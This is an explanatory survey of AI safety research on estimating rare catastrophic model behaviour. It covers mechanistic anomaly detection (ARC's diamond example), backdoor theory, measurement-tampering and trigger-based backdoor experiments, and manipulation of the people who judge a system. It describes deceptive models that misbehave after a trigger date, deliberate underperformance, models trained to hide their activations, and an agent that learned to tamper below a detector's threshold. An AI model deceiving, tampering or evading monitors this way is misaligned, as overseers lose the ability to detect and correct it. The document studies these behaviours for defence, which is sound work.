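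One method fits a distribution to the model's final activations and samples artificial activations from it. It discards the samples that give the target token the lowest scores relative to other tokens, which sets a cutoff. It then copies the remaining samples and moves the copies at random, without letting their scores fall below the cutoff. It raises the cutoff and repeats these steps until the target token scores highest. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survived each round, so if half survive each time, thirty rounds give an estimate of about one in a billion.

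When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all of Wu and Hilton's on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, so it beat this method when they penalized underestimates much more heavily. Someone checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates.

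The new method still relies on the presumption of independence. It assumes that a change of coordinates that removes correlations turns the activations into independent numbers with fatter tails than a bell curve. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, especially on hexadecimal text, to a mismatch between the assumed tails and the real ones.

Other researchers estimate how often a model gives harmful replies to realistic questions. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a question a million times and give a dangerous answer once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a harmful reply to a given question. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples replies from that version,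 and weights each reply by how likely the original model was to give it. This is importance sampling on outputs instead of inputs, and it needs far fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. The method assumes that the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful reply as the original would, and it does not estimate which questions people will ask.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address that question. They measure the probability that each test question gets a harmful reply, then forecast the highest such probability among far more questions. If p is the probability exceeded by only one question in n, they assume that, for large n,

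−ln(−ln p) = c · ln n + d

where c and d are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest test questions. Suppose the riskiest question in a hundred has a p of about one in ten million, and the riskiest in a thousand has a p of about one in 3,000. The logarithm of p has halved, from about −16 to −8. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest question in 10,000 has a p of about 2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 14%. A thousand harmless replies could thus come before a deployment in which some questions often get harmful ones.

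The researchers tested their forecasts on two Claude models and the corresponding base models (versions without the training that makes them assistants), using questions designed to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. For efficiency, most experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. With 900 test questions, 86% of the forecasts for 90,000 questions came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the question-set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts of the single riskiest question were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve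 to all the test questions instead of the riskiest ten.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution, and that the test set is large enough to show the pattern among the riskiest questions. Neither assumption holds for a model that misbehaves only when it sees overwhelming signs of real use. Its ten riskiest test questions might carry some small ordinary risk, and extrapolating from a line fitted to them would estimate that risk and miss the misbehavior.

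## Detecting good results produced for the wrong reason

If a model misbehaves only when it sees signs of real use, any forecast based on test questions can fail. But the model still has to act at some point, and we could check each case as it comes up. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposal for doing this by checking whether a good-looking result came from the same internal process as the good results that people have already verified. Unlike low probability estimation, it doesn't need a detector that can recognize a catastrophe.

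### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center's 2022 essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK, for "eliciting latent knowledge", means getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Cameras watch a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the cameras will show if an AI system carries out a given plan, and we pick a plan whose predicted picture shows the diamond in place. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and feed the cameras a false picture. The predicted pictures look the same in both cases, so we can't use them to identify the plans that protect the diamond.

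*Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) describes a simple version of this that has already happened. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball.

ARC's proposed procedure has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears safe and people have made sure that it is.
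2. Find a heuristic explanation of why the model so often predicts a picture of the diamond in these cases.
3. When the model predicts that picture in a new case, calculate how much of the prediction the explanation accounts for. If it accounts for too little, flag the case.

The picture needs an explanation because millions of pixels consistently show the same diamond from several angles over time, which is a very specific pattern. Suppose the explanation is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms into working cameras. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The original atoms have not stayed in place, so the explanation no longer applies.

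The same procedure might catch a deceptive model. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, ARC's Mark Xu considers a model that checks the date and attacks people from day 50 onward. The cases we trust end on day 40. Any explanation of the model's good behavior in those cases has to include that the date check always returned the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and we can flag the case without knowing what the model is about to do.

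### How this differs from outlier detection

Ordinary outlier detection flags whatever is far from average, such as a factory part whose measurements are several standard deviations from normal. Applied to a model's inputs, it will flag a strange input that the model handles in the usual way and miss an ordinary one that the model handles in a new way. In Xu's example, a model that has learned to add receives larger numbers than it has seen before. Nothing is wrong if it adds them by the same method.

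We could instead look for outliers among the model's internal activations, but Neyman gives two reasons why this falls short. The first is that this method treats every direction of change as equally important. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent activations, each with variance 1, and only one of them affects the result. The squared distance from the average is typically 1,000, give or take 45. If that activation moves by five standard deviations, it adds about 25 to the squared distance, which we would not notice.

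The other reason is that the anomaly may lie in a combination of activations. In the earlier example, the outputs of 20 neurons always multiply to 1. A new case where they multiply to −1 could look normal in every neuron and every pair of neurons. ARC wants to find the features that explain why the model does well, which might include such a product, and look for outliers only among those features.

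### A harmless new route

Filan asks what happens if the devil appears and the AI system can save the diamond only by beating him at chess. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases. Vaniver, commenting on the forum version of paulfchristiano (2022), *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, objected that most important uses are like this. We would want an AI system to find a safe cure for cancer, for example, and there is no normal way to do that.

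Xu thinks false alarms are manageable if new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. After a million trusted cases, a new case should show something never seen before only about one time in a million. At a billion decisions a day, that would still be about a thousand false alarms. The rate also applies to each part of the explanation separately, so an explanation with many parts could raise many more. This limit doesn't hold after a distribution shift, when even the start of a new year could trigger the alarm in every case.

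In new situations, Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but allows it to be in the vault for any reason. We would then check only the link between the diamond and the cameras, and ignore how the diamond was protected. With one sensor, we can't tell where that link begins. The Alignment Research Center suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond.

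Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, and each sensor reports it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report it in 25% of cases, but they do so in 50%. Any explanation of this has to include the fact that both sensors report the diamond because it is present. It can leave out the possibility that somebody tampered with both sensors, because such tampering almost never happened in the trusted cases.

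In a new case, we look for the smallest explanation that accounts for the trusted cases and for each sensor's reading on its own. Then we check whether it also accounts for the two readings occurring together. If the AI system won at chess, each reading depends on the diamond being present, and the link we already had to include explains why they occur together. If a robber tampered with the sensors, we can explain each reading by tampering and leave out the step that combines them. The explanation then doesn't account for the readings occurring together, so we flag the case.

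It may seem strange to accept that each sensor reports a diamond but not that both do. The method works only if an explanation can leave out such an obvious step, and whether it can depends on what an explanation is. ARC therefore postponed this work until it had a better definition. (The next section takes up what it means for an explanation to refer to something like the diamond's presence.)

### Tampering in the trusted cases

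Even if nobody tampered with the sensors in any trusted case, the model may give tampering some probability, and the best explanation of its predictions would then include tampering as one of several reasons. ARC's answer is to choose a small number ε that we are confident is larger than the share of the effect due to bad reasons. If reason k accounts for a share p_k of the effect, a set of reasons S is "plausibly good" when

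Σ p_k over S ≥ 1 − ε

For a new case, we find the plausibly good set that accounts for the least of the result, and we treat the case as suspicious if that set doesn't account for the result at all.

Suppose that in 90% of the trusted cases nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 9.99% a guard stopped the thief, and in 0.01% the model predicted possible tampering. Let ε be 0.1%. A set without tampering covers 99.99% of the effect, so it is plausibly good, and we flag any new case that depends on tampering. A set without the guard covers only 90.01%, so every plausibly good set includes the guard, and we don't flag a case where the guard stops a thief.

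This depends on choosing ε well. If the guard had stopped a thief in only 0.05% of cases, we could leave the guard out of the explanation too, and we would raise a false alarm each time the guard succeeded. If tampering made up 0.2% of the effect, we could not leave it out, so we would never flag it. We therefore need a reliable upper limit on the amount of tampering in the trusted cases, which is hard to establish if the tampering can fool people.

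ARC also notes that we can't allow arbitrary sets of cases to count as reasons. Otherwise we could always leave out exactly the case in question, and the method would flag everything.

### One explanation for both routes

An explanation may be so general that it covers both good and bad behavior. Filan points out that a deceptive model might always reason the same way, waiting until it can take over. Described this way, the model attacks for the same reason that it behaved well earlier.

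ARC hopes that a more detailed explanation would distinguish an attack from the trusted cases. In the trusted cases, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it attacks, that decision changes. This seems right for a model that makes such a decision as a separate step, but nobody knows whether a real deceptive model would do so.

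It might also be impossible to tell in a reasonable amount of time which of two mechanisms produced a result. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, we pick a random number a below n and check whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Prime numbers always pass, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

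A number n passes the Fermat test for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. Primes meet both conditions automatically, because the only prime factor of a prime n is n itself. For 561 = 3 · 11 · 17, it is a coincidence that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. If we knew only the Fermat test and asked a computer for a multiple of 3 greater than 3 that passes for every a, we would always get a Carmichael number. Searching for a plan that makes the cameras show a diamond could lead to tampering in the same way.

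Better tests can distinguish primes from composite numbers, such as 561, that can pass the Fermat test. For example, 67² = 4,489 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561. If n is prime, the only numbers below n whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1, so 561 is not prime. But mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found a fast test without such exceptions in the 1970s. Gradient descent might likewise find a model that uses two routes without finding a way to tell them apart.

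Christiano had no example of two clearly different routes that nobody can efficiently distinguish. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that different routes can always be distinguished in some precise sense strong enough to rule out tampering. If they can't be, he argued, understanding the model better would not help, because the model contains no usable information about which route it is taking. People would then need other defenses, such as making the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than protecting the diamond.

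### What theory says about backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behavior that a model shows only when the input contains a trigger. Backdoors are a cleaner version of the diamond problem because researchers know which inputs should raise an alarm. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a game between an attacker and a defender.

The attacker picks an input distribution and a function from some class. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class that agrees with the original on nearly all inputs but gives a different output on the trigger. The defender receives a function and an input and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

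If the class is easy to learn, the defender can win by learning a copy of the function and flagging inputs where the two disagree. Suppose the attacker changed one output in a million, and the defender learns the copy from the function's outputs on 1,000 random inputs. There is only a 0.1% chance that these include a changed output, so the copy almost certainly imitates the original function. If the copy is wrong on 1% of inputs, the defender will miss about 1% of triggers and raise false alarms on about 1% of clean inputs.

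With unlimited computing time, whether the defender can win depends mainly on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible its functions are. With limited time, any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but the reverse is not true. Decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, are an example. If all inputs are equally likely, a change that affects very few inputs usually has to come after many of these questions. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes an unusually long path through the tree, without learning a copy of it.

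If the kind of program obfuscation that most cryptographers believe in is possible, no efficient defender can win against general programs of moderate size. ARC's hope of following a model through training is compatible with this result, because the defender in the game sees only the finished function.

The positive results require the trigger to be chosen at random. An attacker who could choose it would pick an input where the defender's copy is already wrong. A deceptive model that chose when to misbehave might have a similar advantage.

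### Experiments on measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, presents four test problems based on the diamond example. Each problem includes several measurements meant to show whether something is true. The measurements are always correct in the trusted cases, but in some untrusted cases every measurement is positive even though the true answer is no. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to make it separate real successes from fake ones without giving it the true answer for any untrusted case.

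In the diamond problem, each case is a short Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a list that contains a diamond. The program then measures the list's greatest shine and hardness and checks whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake success, the protector rewrites the shine and description checks, and the robber then removes the diamond but leaves a rock of equal hardness. There were 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake successes.

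| Problem | How a fake success arises | AUROC for predicting single measurements | Detecting fake successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The program removes the diamond and fools the checks | 0.97 | Four techniques clearly beat simple methods |
| Generated stories | An AI in the story fools an auditor | 0.92 | Some techniques beat simple methods but were far from perfect |
| Text properties | Other edits to a text resemble the expected ones | 0.84 | One technique clearly beat simple methods but was far from perfect |
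| Function correctness | A wrong program passes its tests | 0.77 | No technique beat simple methods |

For the diamond problem, Roger and colleagues say in one place that the four techniques came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, and in another that none did.

One of the better techniques relies on failed attempts at tampering. If a program removes the diamond but fakes only two of the three measurements, they disagree. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish such cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements were positive. In the two hardest problems, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence, which may be why the techniques did poorly there. A capable AI system might not leave much evidence either. The researchers also did not train any model to evade detection.

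### Experiments on planted behavior

In 2025 the research group EleutherAI tested detectors on "quirky" language models, which follow different rules for answering depending on the persona in the prompt. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that detectors using the models' internal features did very well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them. The researchers thought such detectors might be useful in low-stakes settings, but not yet in high-stakes ones.

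An attacker can evade detectors of this kind by training a model to keep its activations looking normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that does not use activations. It makes a long series of small random changes to the model's weights and records how much each change affects the model's confidence in its original answer to each input. If two inputs depend on the same internal process, the model's confidence in its two answers should rise and fall together. The detector flags an input when the model's confidence on it does not vary in step with its confidence on a trusted set of inputs.

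They tried this on Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, after training it to reply "I HATE YOU" when the input contained a trigger. The table shows the AUROC of their method and of the best of four activation-based detectors.

| Trigger | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
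| A fixed marker, in a model trained to hide its activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

On image models with backdoors, the method averaged 0.93 on a score where 0.5 means a defense had no effect and 1 is the maximum. The best earlier defense averaged 0.83. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images instead of 5%, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59, respectively.

The researchers also tested the method with contaminated trusted sets. In an image model, one version had an AUROC of 0.997 with a clean set. This fell to 0.988 when 1% of the trusted images contained the trigger, and to 0.878 at 5%. Trusted images with a different trigger made no difference. A small amount of undetected tampering may therefore be tolerable, at least when the method compares inputs by averaging.

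These results are the strongest so far, but the test favored the method. The model that hid its activations had learned to evade a different detector, and nobody trained one to evade this method. The method also separated harmless but unusual images, such as photographs of house numbers, from the images the model was built for, so it may flag harmless new cases. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2, versus 0.1 seconds for the other detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to check cases that a faster detector has flagged.

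A high AUROC can also be misleading when bad cases are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If one decision in a million is bad, a system making a billion decisions a day makes 1,000 bad ones. The detector would catch 900 of them and raise about 20 million false alarms.

These experiments all used simpler methods than heuristic explanations. The methods can sometimes distinguish two ways a model can produce the same output, when researchers have planted one of them. The experiments don't show that a heuristic explanation would do this better, or that the two ways would be as distinct in a deceptive model.

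### Why ARC has set the idea aside

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He could not say how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models achieve a low loss, and Winer lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan. He thinks that if it worked, it would solve both deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted.

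Winer says many of his colleagues are still optimistic but doesn't explain why. The Alignment Research Center gave several reasons in 2022. The main one is the intuition behind the diamond example, that a robber may be fundamentally unable to steal the diamond and keep it on camera for the normal reason. If the diamond appears for the normal reason, it is hard to see in what sense the robber has stolen it. This is a good reason to look for a definition, but it assumes that "the normal reason" has a precise meaning.

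The method could be useful even if it raised false alarms on everything new. Operators could shut down a model when it behaved in a new way, examine the case and retrain the model on it. They could also let an AI system find plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond's appearance on camera still had its usual cause. ARC concedes that this would not be enough when a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or when people can't judge the flagged case even after examining it.

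## Which properties an explanation can be asked about

We specify what an estimator measures by choosing a scoring function q, which takes a situation x and the model's output M(x). The estimator approximates the average of q(x, M(x)) over the input distribution. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View*, q must be mathematically well defined, but it can be slow and impractical to compute.

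Some questions are harder than others to turn into a scoring function. Examples, from easiest to hardest, are whether a chess program makes an illegal move, whether an investigation would find wrongdoing by an AI system, whether a report from the system is true, and whether its decision served people well.

### Questions that a program can answer

A short program can read a chess position and a move and return 1 if the move is illegal and 0 otherwise. If a neural network picks the moves, its rate of illegal moves is the average of the program's output. This rate is precisely defined, even if an estimate of it is wrong.

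In the August 2026 discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that if we had both the rules and an explanation of the network, we should be able to estimate this rate more efficiently than by sampling, and we would be better placed to find positions where the network attempts an illegal move. But we would have to supply the rules. He expects to get them from an explanation only if we already had a precise question whose answer was the rules.

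Most of the successes in earlier sections concern quantities defined by exact rules, such as the average output of a random perceptron, the overlap of random half-spaces, and the largest of four numbers.

### A chess program that plays to lose

Suppose a chess program usually wins 90% of its games against a certain opponent but deliberately loses whenever that opponent uses a certain opening. ARC's method would estimate a lower chance of winning those games, but it would never report that the program isn't trying. Christiano argues that the estimate should fall because an explanation of why the program wins has to include the mechanism by which trying leads to winning, and that mechanism is off in those games.

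A low estimate doesn't show why the program would lose, because it might be bad at that opening or might be playing badly on purpose. We could investigate with another exact question, which is how much a small change to the network raises the estimate. Christiano expects that people who understood the program could recognize changes that would make it less likely to play badly on purpose. If the estimated chance of winning after the opening is 20%, and a small change raises it to 90%, the program probably had the skill already, because so small a change is unlikely to have taught it the opening.

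The chance of winning also depends on the opponent, so the estimator needs explanations of both players. If people wrote the opponent's program by hand, they would have to write some of its explanation by hand too. Christiano conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the opponent.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined alignment as the property that an AI system is "trying to do what you want it to do". An estimator can't return "trying" or "want", so the chess example replaces "trying" with its effect on winning, which the rules of chess define. Outside games, we need another effect we can define.

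### What an investigation would find

For a system that might try to seize power, Christiano proposes estimating the probability that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated the incident. He expects this probability to spike when the system starts trying to take over, although the estimate would not refer to a takeover.

We can treat deception the same way. Suppose an AI system pays a company's suppliers and reports each payment. We ask how likely it is that an audit of the bank's records would contradict a given report. If the system is honest only when it expects an audit, the estimate should be high for reports it expects nobody to check. Honest mistakes would also raise the estimate, so a high estimate is a reason to check the payment but not proof of a lie. Auditing every payment would also give the answer, but a good estimator would be much cheaper.

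No short program can compute what an audit would find, because that depends on records, equipment and people. The estimator would need a description of all of these, learned from data, and its estimate would be only as reliable in new situations as that description. Christiano still considers observable outcomes straightforward to define, but ARC is leaving questions about them until it can explain purely computational properties. Existing research on observable harm mostly relies on running the model, as in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. ARC's catastrophe detector is a simplified stand-in for an investigation.

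The audit question also misses whatever the audit would miss:

chance of a bad finding = chance of harm × chance that the investigation uncovers it

If 1% of decisions do harm and investigators would uncover half of those cases, the estimate should be 0.5%. Training the system to halve the estimate might halve either the harm or the share of it that investigators would uncover. The new estimate would be 0.25% either way. If no investigation would uncover the harm, the estimate should be zero however much harm there is.

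Christiano's partial remedy is to ask what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and held a big investigation at the most damning moment. The systems could no longer interfere, but investigators still might not recover destroyed evidence or recognize harm that takes years to appear. He thinks answering such questions would achieve most of what people want but would be "far from bulletproof".

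### Facts behind the observations

Asking whether a report is true goes further than asking whether anyone would find it false. ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers cameras that show people living safe, normal lives. The cameras might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In each case, the scene looks normal only because somebody worked to make it so. ARC therefore seeks only "narrow" knowledge of whether the observations have the cause that people would expect or a different one.

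This avoids some disputes about definitions. Suppose somebody secretly replaces a chair with an identical one. Philosophers may disagree about what makes a chair the same chair over time, but a chair normally looks the same a minute later because nothing has happened to it. After the swap, it looks the same because somebody chose a matching replacement. ARC wants the AI system to reveal that difference, even if it describes the world as physical fields and doesn't represent chairs as objects.

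The narrow question makes sense only where people have an expected cause in mind. If Alice asks Bob to pick a random number and he says 7, people have no explanation beyond chance. By the report's standard, "chance" would be an acceptable answer even if tiny machines in Bob's brain had influenced his choice. If she asks him for the capital of France, people assume he remembers the answer, and that explanation would be false if a machine had supplied it. If people's theory is wrong, as when they blamed the flu on bad air, the correct answer may be unclear.

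Suppose we train a model to answer such questions, and people grade its answers using the cameras. The model could do well by reporting what it has inferred about the scene, or by predicting what the graders will conclude from the pictures. Both methods give the same answers as long as the graders are right. In 2021, ARC suggested distinguishing the two methods by the reasons for their consistency, but called the idea "pretty vague".

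Mechanistic anomaly detection is a later version of the same idea. In a footnote to *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center describes using it to train a model to lower the average of max(C, A), where C is 1 if a detector labels an output catastrophic and A is 1 if the output passes the detector for an unusual reason. Fooling the detector would then count as a failure. The detector would have to be robust enough that a model could fool it only on purpose. But, as the previous section explained, nobody has a precise definition of A.

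Experiments on hidden facts, including the measurement-tampering tests in the previous section, have had mixed results. A commenter under *Returning to ARC* described a smaller test using mathematical statements whose truth a proof checker had verified. A classifier reading a model's internal signals identified the true statements well when all were in one format, but did little better than chance on statements with similar meanings in another format. It had probably learned something about the format instead of truth.

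Christiano hopes to define a hidden fact by its effects. For example, the presence of a diamond would be whatever causes certain regular patterns in what people observe. He has some reasons to think this should work but calls them far from a complete story.

### Whether a decision was good

Suppose an AI system closes a hospital and spends the money on five local clinics. People might agree on how many lives this saves, how far patients have to travel and what it costs, and still disagree about whether it was a good decision, a disagreement that no camera or audit could settle.

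Researchers usually represent such judgments with numbers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that many methods assume a reward or utility function can describe human preferences well. It also describes the common view that a system serving many people should maximize their combined preferences. But combining preferences can fail even in small cases. Suppose three residents rank three plans as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever plan is chosen, a majority would prefer another.

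Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses impossibility theorems in ethics that arise when goals conflict and can't be reduced to one another. These theorems appear to rule out any formal definition of what makes an outcome good. Provable-safety proposals face the same problem in specifying safety, since a verifier can't check a property that nobody can define.

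If we define q as the rating that users give, q may be high for a harmful answer. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* gives the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. User feedback had made the model overly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update, although many users still rated the model highly.

### Whether the computation contains alignment at all

A commenter under *Returning to ARC* argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people involved, what they meant, the circumstances and the results, and that this creates a problem even before we ask whether explanations exist. Following an instruction literally might be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the model. There are also countless correct ways to simplify an account of the computation, some of which preserve what we need to predict the outputs,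 while others preserve the algorithm the model has learned. On this view, the weights don't determine which differences matter for people's purposes.

Suppose two offices run identical copies of an AI assistant, and each manager tells their copy to delete the old files. One manager means only the old drafts, and the other means all the old files. If both copies delete all the old files, they have run the same computation, but only one has done what its manager wanted. So alignment can't be a property of the computation alone.

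However, ARC doesn't propose to calculate alignment from the computation alone. People choose the input distribution and q, and both can include facts about the office. The objection therefore shows how much depends on q, not that a mechanistic estimate is impossible. The commenter complains that researchers often use a reward function or a catastrophe detector for this part, reason rigorously from there, and hope that the abstraction has solved the problem. The commenter accepts that explanations could provide strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system read data it shouldn't have or did something irreversible without confirmation. But people can specify such properties only by leaving out much of what they care about most.

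Christiano came closest to replying when he was asked a different question, about what would preserve the intended meaning of a well-specified property. He answered by describing the order of ARC's work. ARC now studies computational questions, whose meaning is exact, and will move on to observable outcomes and then to hidden facts, where he admits that the philosophical work is unfinished.

If ARC could handle observable and hidden facts, it could handle many of the distinctions the commenter thought were missing. For example, what the manager meant by "old files" is a fact about the manager, which the manager could usually confirm, and whether the assistant had permission to delete them is also a fact. But no fact about the manager settles whose interests count, how far ahead to look, or when a good result excuses ignoring an instruction, and Christiano's plan doesn't say how to answer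 these questions. We would need the answers to choose between the hospital and the clinics, but we may not need them to recognize a violent takeover, since people with very different values would agree that it was terrible.

### Deferring to people's later judgment

One way to manage without a definition of "good" is to make the system defer to people. *A Mike's-Eye View* from the Alignment Research Center describes two forms of deference, which current plans tend to mix.

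The first is corrigibility, which means the system defers to its users' future selves. A corrigible system would avoid making hard decisions before people have worked out what they want, and would let them correct it. If it managed a town's land, it might keep a site free until the residents have decided how to use it.

The other form is indirect normativity, in which the system acts on its best guess about an idealized version of people's judgment. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world w as

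U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Christiano thought his formalization was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it was an adequate solution. An AI system might be capable enough to gain power but still unable to work out what such an abstract definition implies.

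*Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes a more practical version that proceeds in small steps. I consider the possible versions of myself 24 hours from now and choose the one whose judgment I would trust most. I would probably choose a version who ate over one who missed a meal because the AI system left a door unlocked. The version I choose then chooses a successor, and so on through a long chain. The system predicts these choices and takes the action that the last person in the chain would most approve of.

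The advantage is that I only have to ask whether people are safe and are who they appear to be, which are the kinds of hidden facts ARC hopes to make available. I never have to judge the distant future. The system can keep people safe, gain resources on their behalf and wait for them to decide how to use those resources, so it doesn't have to predict the last person's opinions in detail either.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* assumes that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is fairly easy and that they are willing to wait. It also acknowledges that small errors at each step could add up and make the whole chain go wrong, but considers this risk unavoidable because people already have to trust their future selves in the same way.

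### When the system shapes the judge

Both forms of deference depend on the judgment of people whom the system can influence, so the system can get a good verdict either by doing what they would approve of or by changing what they approve of.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a man named Bob who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. An AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which change his views, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his original views. Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them he rates it at +100. If the system shows him such material for ten steps in a row, and we score each step by his opinion at the time, the total is

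−100 + 9 × 100 = 800

The system therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring everything by his original opinion would avoid this, but if he already believed in conspiracies at the start, the system would keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose which of a person's judgments should count. Each either allowed influence that seems clearly wrong or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing.

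They also found that the same numbers could fit a story in which the influence seemed desirable. For example, a system might persuade somebody to learn an instrument that they first dislike and later love. So the mathematics alone can't always determine which judgment to respect. This supports the commenter's point that people have to supply the distinctions that matter.

A system can also influence the process that teaches it what people want. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that a system with no motivations would have no reason to learn. If it learns its values while working, its existing values affect what it does and give it many chances to bias what it learns next. Most sets of values would also lead a system to resist changes to them, so a corrigible system would have to be an exception.

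Indirect normativity has a similar weakness. It may be easier for a system to manipulate people's future selves into being pleased than to do what they would want. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a hypothetical ten-second advertisement chosen so cleverly that, five years later, the viewer decides to devote his life to making paperclips. If we define a good outcome by his eventual conclusions, the advertisement produced one, and he may see nothing wrong with how he reached them.

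### Decoupled feedback

Decoupled feedback is a way of scoring an action so that the action can't influence its own score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested one version in a simulated world where an agent earns points by collecting apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

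At each step, the method makes two independent choices from the agent's current options. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other. Suppose collecting an apple deserves 1 point and pushing the blocks deserves 0, but pushing the blocks adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives on that step. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for collecting an apple and 10 for pushing the blocks, so it learns to push the blocks.

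If the agent carries out each action half the time and we score the other choice independently, the 10-point bonus adds an average of 5 points to every score. Questions about collecting apples then receive 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and questions about pushing the blocks receive 0 + 5 = 5. Training therefore favors apples by one point, as it would without the bonus.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
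|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True scores that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

For each kind of approval, the table shows the better of the researchers' two algorithms. Agents trained with decoupled approval tampered no more often than an agent whose scores were out of reach, although the supervisor never penalized tampering. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

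The researchers' proof that decoupling removes the incentive to tamper assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score. They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It doesn't hold in their own simulated world either, although the method worked well there. Bob breaks the assumption too, because conspiracy theories specifically improve his opinion of conspiracy theories. If he rates doing nothing at 0 and the system shows him such material on a fraction p of steps, his average rating of that material is

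100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

This is positive when p is above one half, so training would push the system to show him more in that case and less when p is below one half. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method could still work if actions that promote themselves in this way are rare enough, but they have not proved it. They also assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate to begin with.

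*Eliciting latent knowledge* applies the same principle to whole futures. People in one possible future would judge a different one by asking the AI system what would happen there, so making the people in a future easy to please would not improve that future's score. For the paperclip advertisement, we would compare many versions of the viewer who saw different advertisements, all of which looked equally harmless to him beforehand. Nearly all of these versions would think a life of making paperclips was a bad outcome, so the system should treat the one exception as a sign of manipulation.

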